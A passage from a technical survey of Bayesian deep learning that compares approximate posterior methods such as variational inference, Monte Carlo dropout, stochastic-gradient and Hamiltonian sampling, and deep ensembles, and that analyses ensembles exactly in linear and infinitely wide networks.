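MacKay had already written in 1992 that the diagonal approximation "is no good" for this reason. Storing all the correlations is impractical, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need on the order of 10¹² parameters to do so. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that deep networks need them less. When a linear network multiplies three matrices with independent entries, the entries of the product can all be correlated, so depth can supply the correlations that each layer lacks. They also prove that, for regression, a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers has some mean-field distribution that reproduces any given posterior predictive distribution as closely as desired. This proves that a good q exists, but it does not guarantee that maximising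 the bound will find it. They agree that the mean-field restriction may do harm in small or shallow networks.

Cost and poor accuracy kept the method away from large networks for years. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, addressed both with an optimiser called IVON. Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight in order to scale its steps. IVON keeps a running estimate h of the loss's second derivative instead, and the standard deviation of the weight follows from it:

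σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where λ is normally the number of training examples and δ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a million examples and h + δ = 0.01, σ is 0.01. Each step draws weights w from the current Gaussian with mean m, computes the ordinary gradient g at w, and estimates the second derivative as g(w − m)/σ². The reasoning is that if the slope tends to rise as w moves away from m, the loss curves upwards. The step then updates h, with a correction that keeps h + δ positive, and moves m by an amount proportional to (g + δm)/(h + δ).

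Shen and colleagues trained a 773-million-parameter GPT-2 language model this way in nearly the same time as with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. For their image classifiers, they averaged the predictions of 64 draws.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout discourages overfitting by switching off a random selection of hidden units at each training step. Normally all units are active at test time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on, running each input through the network T times with different units switched off, and averaging the T predictions. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

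Gal and Ghahramani treat dropout as variational inference. Switching off a unit sets a column of the next weight matrix to zero, so the approximating distribution q(w) is over matrices whose columns take either their trained values or zero. They show that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximately minimises the KL divergence from q(w) to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several random functions. The target is the posterior of this related model, with a particular prior, and the derivation involves approximations.

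This q has an enormous number of separate points, and Gal and Ghahramani call it highly multimodal, but every point comes from the same trained matrices. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, 2022) therefore count dropout in one network among the methods that sample from a single mode. The user also chooses the dropout rate beforehand. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 hidden-unit contributions of 0.1 each, and dropout removes each with probability 0.1. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.3. A posterior would normally narrow as data accumulate, but this standard deviation is the same after a thousand training examples or a million unless the contributions change.

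The spread of predictions across dropout passes can still be informative. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values far beyond the period covered. The ordinary dropout network confidently predicted an absurd value. Leaving dropout on during prediction still gave an absurd value, but the results varied widely between passes.

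### Stochastic-gradient sampling

Samplers make no assumption about the posterior's shape. Langevin sampling changes gradient descent by adding noise at every step:

w ← w − (ε/2) ∇L(w) + √ε z

where ε is the step size and z is a fresh standard Gaussian draw for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards a good fit, and the noise keeps them from settling. After a warm-up period the program stores the weights at intervals, and each stored network later contributes one prediction. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of training examples, as ordinary training does, which makes each step cheap. Stochastic-gradient HMC adds momentum, so that the path keeps its direction for longer, together with friction that offsets the extra noise from the batches.

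The sampler's path has the posterior as its long-run distribution only as the step size goes to zero. The Metropolis–Hastings rule corrects the error from finite steps. It compares the posterior density before and after each proposed move and randomly rejects some moves, at rates that make the long-run distribution exactly the posterior. The comparison requires a pass through all the training data, so stochastic-gradient samplers normally skip it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, call these samplers fundamentally biased because they omit this correction and because using batches adds noise.

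A posterior over a single weight, with mean 0 and variance 1, shows both effects. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, the formula above settles at a variance of 1.11. If the batches add noise of variance 10 to the gradient, it settles at 2.22. A step size of 0.04 reduces these variances to 1.01 and 1.11, but the path needs roughly ten times as many steps to cover the same distance.

In larger problems the bias also depends on the structure of the gradient noise. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) ran samplers on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers and added artificial noise to the gradients. They measured the squared error in the estimate of each variable's mean square, divided by the variance of that square. On one target, a sampler with exact gradients had an error of 0.0001. SGLD's error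 was 0.033 when the noise was equally strong in all directions, 0.189 when it was correlated across directions and 0.328 when its strength varied with position. Noise from real mini-batches is often far from equal in all directions.

Researchers disagree about whether to restore the acceptance step. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) argue against it for neural networks in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*. The more weights a network has, the smaller the steps must be to keep the rejection rate down, so the sampler becomes very slow. Without the acceptance step, they say, a slightly smaller step size makes the bias negligible compared with the errors from a bad starting point and too few samples. Sommer and Rügamer agree, but the argument depends on careful tuning, and they describe stochastic-gradient samplers as highly sensitive to batch size, step size and noise level.

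### Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface L(w). Each iteration begins by drawing a random Gaussian momentum for every weight. The program then simulates the particle's motion in many small "leapfrog" steps, which alternate between updating the momentum from the gradient of L and updating the position from the momentum. At the end, it uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to accept or reject the new position. A perfect simulation would conserve the particle's total energy, and the program would accept every move. If the simulated energy has risen by 0.5, the program accepts with probability exp(−0.5), about 0.61. An accepted position becomes the next sample, and after a rejection the old position is repeated as the next sample.

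The only assumption is that the program can compute L and its gradient over all the training data at every leapfrog step. Izmailov and colleagues changed their network to meet this requirement. They replaced the kinked ReLU units with smooth ones and removed batch normalisation, which makes one example's output depend on the other examples in its batch.

HMC takes a lot of computation because each simulated path is long. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a length of π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, so that each sample is far from the last. With a standard deviation of 0.45 and a step size of 0.00001, a single sample takes about 70,000 passes through the training data. They ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips for an image network of only 20 layers, and did not propose it as a practical method.

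One of their tuning experiments bears on the dispute about the acceptance step. They ran 50 iterations at each of four step sizes without applying the acceptance rule, but recorded how often it would have accepted. As the step size rose fifty-fold, this rate fell from 72% to 46%, 22% and 12.5%. The log predictive density stayed nearly constant over the first three step sizes (−0.331, −0.341, −0.341), then dropped to −0.895 at the largest. Moderate simulation error thus did little harm to the predictions, though it may have done more to the posterior approximation, which this score does not measure.

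### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains M ordinary networks and averages their predictions. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, such as the usual cross-entropy for a classifier. Every member trains on the whole training set, but with different random initial weights and a different order of examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which the network additionally learns from inputs slightly altered to raise its loss. They treated this as optional, and "deep ensemble" now usually means the version without it.

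Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write the implied approximation as

q(w) = (1/M) Σ δ(w − w_m)

where δ puts all its mass on a single point and w_m is the solution that member m reached. Each mode therefore has no width, and all members count equally. Suppose the posterior has two modes, with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, whose networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The exact average is 0.74. If half the training runs end in each mode, the ensemble predicts 0.5. More members won't help, because the proportions depend on where gradient descent tends to end up, which need not match the posterior masses.

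### Bayesian deep ensembles

To also describe the weights around each ensemble member, Jordahn and colleagues replace each point in the formula with a small Gaussian. They fit it either by the Laplace approximation or by SWAG, which uses the mean and covariance of the weights that gradient descent visits late in training. The alternative is to start a sampler from every member.

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues do the latter, with a sampler called microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo. Its particle moves at constant speed. The gradient of L only turns it, and a little random noise also perturbs its direction so that the path does not repeat itself. For each of the K chains, their procedure is:

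1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Run 50,000 warm-up steps, which move the chain away from the training solution and tune the step size and the strength of the noise.
3. Run 10,000 sampling steps and keep every 10th or every 100th network.
4. Average the predictions of all the networks kept, from all the chains.

The warm-up is necessary because sampling has to start from a typical draw from the posterior, and the training solution is not one, even though it has the highest density in its neighbourhood. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, for example, almost all draws lie about 32 units from the peak, because there is much more volume at that distance than near the peak.

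Each step needs two gradient computations, so a chain always takes 120,000 gradient computations. An earlier Bayesian deep ensemble used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of HMC, and took up to about 1.1 million. On a bicycle rental dataset, with networks of two 16-unit layers, training the members took 5.7 minutes. Sampling added 5.4 minutes with the microcanonical sampler and 48 minutes with the No-U-Turn Sampler.

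These runs used the full training set for every gradient. Sommer, Diao and colleagues adapted the sampler to batches, letting the batch noise replace the deliberately added noise. According to their theory, this works if the noise is equally strong in all directions and introduces a bias otherwise, so they rescale the weights to even out the noise. On the target where SGLD scored 0.189 under correlated noise, their sampler scored 0.502 without rescaling and 0.055 with it (lower is better).

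### What the methods cost

Daxberger and colleagues timed several methods against a single ordinary network. Deep ensembles, mean-field variational inference and a version of stochastic-gradient HMC took between two and five times as long, both to train and to predict. SWAG almost doubled the training time, and with 30 samples it took more than ten times as long to predict. The last-layer Laplace approximation added almost no time to training or prediction. The table combines these timings with the computational requirements that follow from the algorithms.

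| Method | Region explored | Training cost | Prediction cost | Exact in what limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, linearised | One mode | One network plus a curvature computation | About one pass for the last-layer version | Only if the posterior is Gaussian and the full Hessian is used |
| Mean-field variational inference | One mode | About one network with IVON, two to five with older methods | One pass per draw | Only if the posterior is a Gaussian with independent weights |
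| Monte Carlo dropout | Variations on one trained network | One network | T passes | None |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | One mode, or several with restarts | A few networks | One pass per stored sample | Step size to zero, number of steps to infinity |
| Full-batch HMC | Several in principle | Tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample | One pass per stored sample | Number of samples to infinity |
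| Deep ensemble | Several modes, one point in each | M networks | M passes | None in general |
| Bayesian deep ensemble (microcanonical) | Several modes and their surroundings | Roughly twice a deep ensemble | One pass per stored sample, over all chains | Chains long enough to move between modes, step size to zero |

For samplers, the bottleneck has moved from training to prediction. Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the optimisation before it, but that predicting with the stored networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as predicting with one.

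Many of those networks may be unnecessary. *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Sommer, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a chain once its samples fit held-out validation data convincingly better than its first sample. For 16 chains of a 22-million-parameter image model, the rule kept about 10 samples per chain instead of 100. The shortened chains had a log predictive density of −0.795, compared with −0.759 for all 1,600 samples and −0.905 for the plain ensemble. On another image network, the gap between the shortened and full chains was larger.

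### Four departures from exact marginalisation

Even a perfect search cannot find the posterior in a **restricted family** of distributions that does not contain it. This limits the Laplace approximation, mean-field variational inference and dropout, and more computing time does not help. The approximation can be too narrow, as independent Gaussians were in the example with two weights, or extend too far, as the Gaussian of Immer and colleagues did. Linearising causes a similar error because it restricts the network to a simpler function. A richer family reduces the error but needs more parameters.

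**Unexplored modes** are a separate problem. In the toy posterior with settings A and B, a method that never leaves A predicts 0.9 instead of 0.7. How much this matters for real networks is less clear. Daxberger and colleagues report that a single mode may be less limiting in practice than one might think. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computing, two or three HMC chains did only slightly better than one. Sommer and Rügamer, citing later work on the same kinds of model, consider running many chains in parallel much more important. A method that reaches several modes can still approximate the posterior poorly if it weights them wrongly, as a deep ensemble may.

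Averaging too few samples leaves random error, even when every sample comes from the right distribution. If the predicted probability of "cat" has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the posterior, the average of 5 independent draws is typically off by 0.09, and that of 100 draws by 0.02. Consecutive samples from a chain are correlated, so they reduce this error less than independent samples would. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues tune their sampler on the assumption that 1,000 stored networks reduce it about as much as 100 independent ones. Samples taken before a chain has reached the posterior add a further error, which a longer warm-up reduces. More samples can't correct for drawing from the wrong distribution, so a million draws from a mean-field Gaussian give a very precise estimate of the wrong average.

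The last departure is an **altered target**, where the method approximates a distribution other than the posterior defined by the prior and likelihood. Tempering does this explicitly by raising the posterior to a power 1/T. A temperature T below one gives a cold posterior, which is sharper than the one given by Bayes' rule. In the toy example, T = 1/2 squares the 3:1 odds in favour of A to 9:1 and moves the average prediction from 0.7 to 0.82. Setting λ in IVON above the number of training examples has a similar effect, because each example then counts more than once.

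Data augmentation changes the target posterior less visibly. Image networks usually train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each photograph, and these copies are not independent observations. Izmailov and colleagues left augmentation out of their HMC runs, partly because the loss averaged over random copies cannot be cleanly interpreted as a likelihood. The posterior they studied therefore corresponds to a different training procedure from the one most practitioners use.

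Early stopping has a similar effect on methods that begin with a trained network. If training halts when the validation error starts to rise, the weights are not at a minimum of L, and where they end up depends on the initial weights and the learning rate, which appear in neither the prior nor the likelihood. The Laplace approximation then drops a first-order term that is not zero, and the members of a deep ensemble stop short of the modes. The stopping rule of Sommer, Schulte and colleagues also changes the target distribution, because it discards chains that do not improve on the validation data. They acknowledge that this favours high-performing modes more than the posterior volume justifies.

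## Exact calculations in linear models and very wide networks

We can compare an ensemble's predictions exactly with those of the posterior in linear models with Gaussian noise and in neural networks with infinitely wide layers, which train like linear models. In both settings, formulas give the posterior and the distribution of the trained ensemble members.

### Two weights and one observation

Suppose the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has independent weights, each with the prior N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The only training example has input (1, 0) and output 1, and the output includes Gaussian noise of variance 1. Because x₂ is zero, the example is informative only about w₁. The prior mean of w₁ is 0 and the observed value is 1. Both have variance 1, so they get equal weight and the posterior for w₁ is N(0.5, 0.5). The posterior for w₂ is still N(0, 1). At the new input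 (1, 1), the prediction w₁ + w₂ has mean 0.5 and variance 1.5. All of this variance is epistemic, and the noise in a new output would add an aleatoric variance of 1.

Each member of a very large ensemble starts from weights (a₁, a₂) drawn from the prior. Gradient descent on the squared error moves w₁ until it equals 1 but never moves w₂, because the gradient for w₂ contains the factor x₂ = 0. The members end at (1, a₂), so their predictions at (1, 1) have mean 1 and variance 1.

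The ensemble is wrong only about w₁, because its members fit a noisy observation as if it were exact. If the noise variance were zero, the posterior would put w₁ at exactly 1 and the ensemble would match it. In this model, an ordinary deep ensemble therefore performs exact Bayesian inference for noise-free data, with the distribution of starting weights as the prior. Starting weights with variance 4 would raise the variance at (1, 1) to 4. Practitioners usually choose the scale of the starting weights to make training stable, but here it also determines how uncertain the ensemble is about w₂.

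Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, corrects the ensemble's mean but removes its spread. With the penalty that matches the prior, the loss is (1 − w₁)² + w₁² + w₂². Its only minimum is (0.5, 0), so every member ends there.

Suppose the penalty instead pulls each member towards its own starting point (a₁, a₂). The loss is then (1 − w₁)² + (w₁ − a₁)² + (w₂ − a₂)², which is smallest at w₁ = (1 + a₁)/2 and w₂ = a₂. The mean is right and w₂ has the right variance, but the variance of w₁ is 0.25, half of what it should be. The other half should come from the noise in the observation. If each member also trains on its own perturbed target, 1 + ε with ε drawn from N(0, 1), then w₁ = (1 + ε + a₁)/2, which has variance 0.5, and every member is an exact draw from the posterior.

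| Ensemble | w₁: mean, variance | w₂: mean, variance | Prediction at (1, 1): mean, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Trained to zero error | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Weight decay towards zero | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Pull towards own start | 0.5, 0.25 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1.25 |
| Pull towards own start, noisy target | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |

Early stopping can replace the pull towards the initial weights. Gradient descent with tiny steps on ½(1 − w₁)², starting from w₁ = a₁, multiplies the distance between w₁ and 1 by e^(−t) after training time t. At t = log 2 the distance has halved, so w₁ is again (1 + a₁)/2.

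### Sampling by optimising

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the last recipe is exact for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Let the rows of X be the training inputs, σ² the noise variance and λ the prior variance of each weight, with prior mean zero. The posterior covariance is A⁻¹, where

A = XᵀX/σ² + I/λ

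Each member draws noisy targets ỹ and a starting point a, and minimises

Σ (ỹᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/λ) ‖w − a‖²

The solution is w = A⁻¹(Xᵀỹ/σ² + a/λ). The noise in the targets contributes XᵀX/σ² to the covariance of the term in parentheses, and the random starting point contributes I/λ. These sum to A, so the covariance of w is A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, as required. Without the target noise, the covariance would be A⁻¹(I/λ)A⁻¹, which is too small.

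This procedure, called sample-then-optimise, is useful because inverting A is infeasible for a model with millions of weights, while minimising a loss is routine. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) applies it to the linear approximation of a trained network used in the Laplace method. The paper also moves the target noise from the data term to the penalty, whose gradient can be computed exactly at every step. This may reduce the mini-batch noise in the gradient, provided the data do not determine the weights strongly relative to the prior. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), the optimum is given by a known formula that corrects a draw from the prior for its misfit to the data. In the two-weight model, this formula is w₁ = a₁ + (ỹ − a₁)/2.

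Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) left out the target noise in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* and trained networks with only the pull towards a random point, which they call an anchor. They show that for Gaussian posteriors this gives the right mean but generally too little variance. The variance could be exact if the anchors had a wider distribution than the prior. In the two-weight model, the anchors for w₁ would need variance 2. Choosing that width requires knowing in advance how strongly the data constrain each weight, which is infeasible for a network.

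They identify two cases in which anchors drawn from the prior are enough. One is a weight that the training data do not affect, like w₂. The other is a set of perfectly correlated weights, where a change in one can compensate exactly for a change in another. They argue that networks contain both. The data do not affect the outgoing weight of a hidden unit that is inactive on every training point, and two units that switch on between the same two training points have perfectly correlated outgoing weights. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the anchored ensemble's predictions came closer to those of an exact Bayesian method as the networks became wider and the ensemble larger. A small gap remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units each.

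The collapse under weight decay is milder in real networks, because members can end at different minima. Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on photographs of clothing and tested them on images of noise. The share of predictions made with at least 90% confidence was 14.3% with weight decay, 4.5% with no penalty and 0.6% with anchors. On handwritten digits the shares were 7.2%, 10.4% and 4.1%, in the same order. Anchoring had the lowest share both times, and weight decay had a lower share than no penalty only on the digits.

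Osband and colleagues preferred to express the prior as a function, making each ensemble member the sum of a trainable network and a second network whose random weights never change. In a linear model this is equivalent to the pull towards a random start, but in their reinforcement-learning experiments it worked much better. In their example, an agent has never received a reward. An ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, which gives the agent no incentive to explore, whereas the fixed random networks keep the members' predictions different in situations the agent has not met. Adding these networks also improved the ensemble's joint predictions in the Neural Testbed.

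### Infinite width brings in two kernels

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A function of two inputs, the kernel, gives the covariances. The output of a wide network with random weights is a sum of many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, the untrained network f₀ is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel

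κ(x, x′) = E[f₀(x) f₀(x′)]

In the 1990s, Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and suitably scaled random weights approaches a zero-mean Gaussian process as its width grows. If the distribution of starting weights is the prior, exact Bayesian inference in this limit needs only the process's kernel κ. For training inputs X with noise-free outputs Y, the posterior at x has mean κ(x,X) κ(X,X)⁻¹ Y and variance κ(x,x) − κ(x,X) κ(X,X)⁻¹ κ(X,x).

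Gradient descent involves a second kernel. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of two gradients with respect to all the weights, that of the output at x and that of the output at x′. It measures how much a training step on x′ moves the output at x. In a finite network, Θ depends on the random weights and changes during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, building on work by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, proved that with small enough steps both effects vanish at infinite width. The network then remains equal to its linear approximation around the starting weights. (The Laplace method linearises around the trained weights.) Individual weights barely move, but their changes add up to a finite change in the output. After training to zero squared error, the network is

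f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Each trained member is its random initial function f₀ plus a correction for f₀'s errors on the training data. The correction is linear in f₀, so the trained ensemble is Gaussian too. Its covariance depends on both kernels, because κ describes the random initial functions and Θ describes how training corrects them. Lee and colleagues conclude that in general the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

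A calculation with one training example shows how large the mismatch can be. Consider an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, scaled so that κ(x,x) = 1 for inputs of length one. For two such inputs at an angle φ,

κ = (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ)/π and Θ = κ + (1 − φ/π) cos φ

Suppose the training output is 1 and the new input lies at 60° to the training input. Between the two inputs, κ is 0.609 and Θ is 0.942, while Θ(x,x) is 2. Training therefore changes each member's output at the new input by 0.942/2 = 0.471 times its initial error on the training example.

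| At 60° from the training input | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior with prior kernel κ | 0.609 | 0.629 |
| Ordinary ensemble, all layers trained | 0.471 | 0.648 |
| Exact posterior with prior kernel Θ | 0.471 | 1.556 |

The ensemble has the mean of the Θ posterior but nearly the variance of the other posterior. Rescaling Θ cannot make the Θ posterior's variance match the ensemble's, because it multiplies the variance by the same factor at every angle, and the ensemble's variance is 42% of the Θ posterior's at 60° but 47% at 90°.

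The mismatch disappears if only the last layer is trained. The gradient with respect to that layer's weights consists of the last hidden layer's activations, whose dot product converges to κ. The two kernels are then equal, and each member is an exact draw from the κ posterior. The drawback is that the hidden layers keep their random weights. Lee and colleagues mention another possible exception, networks with linear units and no biases, for which the kernels are proportional. The two-weight model is the simplest example, which is why the ordinary ensemble was exact there for noise-free data.

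Lee and colleagues checked the formulas against 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units each, trained on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the networks' outputs matched the predictions well throughout training. The exact κ posterior was similar to the distribution of these outputs, but noticeably different.

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, use the formulas to study a training set that contains every rotated copy of each example, for a finite set of rotations. They prove that if all copies of an example have the same label, rotating the input in these ways does not change the average prediction of an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks. This holds at every stage of training and for inputs unlike the training data, although the individual members' predictions do change. With finite width or few members, the symmetry is only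 approximate.

### Adding the missing variance

In the ReLU example, Θ(x,x) is 2 but the untrained network has a variance of only 1. The last layer contributes κ to Θ, and the earlier layers contribute the remainder, Θ − κ. The initial function has randomness that matches the last layer's part and none that matches the rest. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, add the missing part directly. For each member, they:

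1. Draw the starting weights as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights and set its last layer to zero.
3. Define δ(x) as the dot product of this second set with the gradient of the network's output at the starting weights.
4. Train the sum of the network and δ, keeping δ fixed.

At infinite width, δ is Gaussian with kernel Θ − κ and independent of the initial function, so their sum has kernel Θ. Training also uses Θ to correct this sum, so each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior of the Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ. For noisy data, He and colleagues perturb the targets and pull the weights towards their initial values, as in the two-weight model. They describe the extra computation as negligible.

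The correction leaves the ensemble's mean unchanged and never lowers its variance. He et al. prove that, for noise-free data, the corrected ensemble's variance is at least as large as the ordinary ensemble's, which is at least as large as the κ posterior's. The example's values, 1.556, 0.648 and 0.629, follow this order.

The corrected ensemble is Bayesian for a different prior from the one the starting weights define. In this limit, a Bayesian neural network whose prior is the distribution of the starting weights has the κ posterior, and the correction moves the ensemble's variance further from that posterior's. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the corrected ensemble as an approximation to that network. He and colleagues also acknowledge that theory cannot determine in general when the wider spread will help, because real models are always misspecified. They expect it to help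 where ordinary ensembles are overconfident, for example when the test data differ from the training data.

Their experiments partly support this. On a curve with 20 training points in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, only the corrected ensemble's variances matched the exact Θ posterior. On flight delays, they trained on the first 700,000 records from 2008 and tested on later ones. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the records immediately after the training data, but deteriorated less as the gap in time grew. On handwritten digits, the correction raised the error by about 0.2%. When the test set also included images from another dataset, with every prediction on those images counted as an error, the corrected ensembles had over 15% lower error among predictions with at least 0.6 confidence. In a harder test with convolutional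 networks trained on photographs, the methods showed no clear difference.

### One pair of networks instead of an ensemble

When the members of an infinitely wide ensemble are trained with squared error, the training labels Y affect the mean of their predictions but not the variance. The variance, which measures how much the members disagree, depends on the training inputs, so a method that uses no labels could reproduce it.

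One such method is random network distillation, in which a predictor network learns to copy a second network with fixed random weights, using only the training inputs. The predictor's squared error at a new input measures how novel that input is, and reinforcement-learning agents use it to decide where to explore. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that, at infinite width, half the expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. Before training, the error is the difference between two independent random networks, so its kernel is 2κ. Training corrects this difference in the same way that it corrects an ensemble member's initial function. In the ReLU example at 60°, the expected squared error is 1.296, twice the ensemble variance of 0.648.

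Practical versions give both networks K outputs on shared hidden layers and average the K squared errors. At infinite width the outputs are independent despite the shared layers, and half the average has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 ensemble members. With four outputs, the score's standard deviation is 71% of its mean, the same as for the sample variance of a five-member ensemble. With 512 outputs this falls to 6%, and the user still trains only one predictor.

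Replacing the fixed network with the δ of He and colleagues turns the errors into draws from the Θ posterior, centred on zero. Adding an estimate of the posterior mean gives full posterior samples. Zanger and colleagues tested both equivalences on ten training points with two-layer networks. The gap between the distillation error and the ensemble variance fell sharply as the networks widened.

The main text's formula for a trained network mistakenly has a minus sign before the correction, which would make the output at a training input 2f₀ − y instead of y. The formula derived in the appendix is correct, and the covariances in the theorems agree with it.

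### Disagreement as the effect of more capacity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a less favourable reading of ensemble variance. They study random-feature regression,

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ φ(ωᵢ, x) θᵢ

where the D features φ(ωᵢ, x) have random parameters ωᵢ that never change, and training adjusts only the weights θᵢ. This is like a network with one hidden layer in which only the last layer trains. The number of features D exceeds the number of training examples N, so the model can fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. The members of an ensemble differ only in their random features.

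Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The result holds at every input and for any D above N, under mild conditions on the features. (ReLU features fail one of the conditions, but arbitrarily close approximations to them satisfy it.) The variance of the ensemble is the expected squared distance between a member and the average, so it is also

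E[(h_D(x) − h_∞(x))²]

where h_D is a member and h_∞ is the infinitely wide model. Ensemble variance therefore measures how much a member's prediction would change if the model had unlimited capacity.

This need not conflict with a Bayesian reading. If the features are Gaussian, the variance is

r²(x) · ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

where r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the same kernel, and ‖h_∞‖ measures the size of the infinite model's function. Inputs then have the same ranking by ensemble variance as by posterior variance. The absolute size is a different matter. With 6 training examples, going from 200 to 400 features roughly halves the ensemble variance although the data are the same. Doubling all the training outputs quadruples it, while the posterior variance does not change.

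For other features, ensemble variance and posterior variance can even rank inputs differently. A ReLU feature max(0, ω·x) is not Gaussian, and covariance does not fully describe how its values at different inputs depend on each other. If the training set has at least as many examples as the input has dimensions, knowing ω·x at the training inputs generally determines ω, and so the feature's value at every other input. The ensemble variance then contains a second factor that changes with x. With 6 examples and 200 ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that ensemble variance and posterior variance differed substantially across the input range. They warn against relying on ensemble variance for safety-critical decisions or for choosing which data to collect.

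Their theory also implies that an ensemble predicts about as well as one larger model with the same total number of features. In an experiment with real neural networks on 12,000 records of California house prices, ensembles of three-layer networks had nearly the same test error as single larger networks with the same number of parameters. The two approaches remain close under a small weight penalty, because the gap between an infinite ensemble and an infinite model grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

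The capacity interpretation is incomplete for ordinary deep ensembles, because the theory behind it assumes that each member starts with a trainable layer of zeros and so has no random initial function. In the limit that Lee and colleagues study, capacity is infinite but the members still disagree, because each keeps part of its initial function. Their variance in the ReLU example is 0.648. A real ensemble has both sources of spread, and the theorems do not determine how much each contributes.

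### Where the assumptions fail

All the infinite-width results depend on a tangent kernel that does not change during training. Networks of practical size learn features: their hidden layers adapt to the data, and the kernel changes with them. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks with width but grows with the size of the training set, and they suspect that some layers of modern networks are far from the linear regime. Zanger and colleagues' multi-output result requires outputs that share hidden layers to be independent, which also depends on there being no feature learning. Dern and colleagues allow finite width, but their features are fixed by construction.

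The Gaussian formulas also require squared error, whereas most classifiers train with cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, some class scores grow without limit, and Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation can become much worse late in training. Bobby He and colleagues avoided this problem by treating class labels as numerical targets and rescaling the predictions afterwards. The theorems of Zanger and colleagues also assume that training takes infinitely small steps on the full training set and that this set does not change. Real training uses mini-batches, and an exploring agent collects new data as it learns.

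Linearity also removes the separate modes that appear in many explanations of why deep ensembles work. In a linear model with squared error, the solutions with zero error form one connected set, which in the two-weight model is the line w₁ = 1. These calculations therefore cannot test Wilson's argument that each ensemble member sits at a different peak of the posterior. Theories that interpret a finite ensemble as empirical Bayes or as a form of bootstrap do not need the infinite-width limit.

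## Theories of what a finite deep ensemble approximates

Practical ensembles consist of a handful of networks of ordinary width, so the exact formulas do not apply to them. But the members differ only in their random seeds, so their predictions for any input are still independent draws from a single distribution. The average of M members estimates the average over all possible seeds, with an expected squared error equal to the between-member variance divided by M. This error soon becomes too small to matter. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the warm phase of a Pacific climate cycle, and found that forecasts stopped improving at roughly 10 to 20 members.

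Researchers disagree about how the average over seeds relates to the Bayesian model average.

### Well-placed points

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembling is close to Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian prediction requires the average of p(y|x,w) over the posterior, and sampling from the posterior is only one way to estimate it. If two weight settings compute almost the same function, including the second barely changes the estimate, however probable that setting is.

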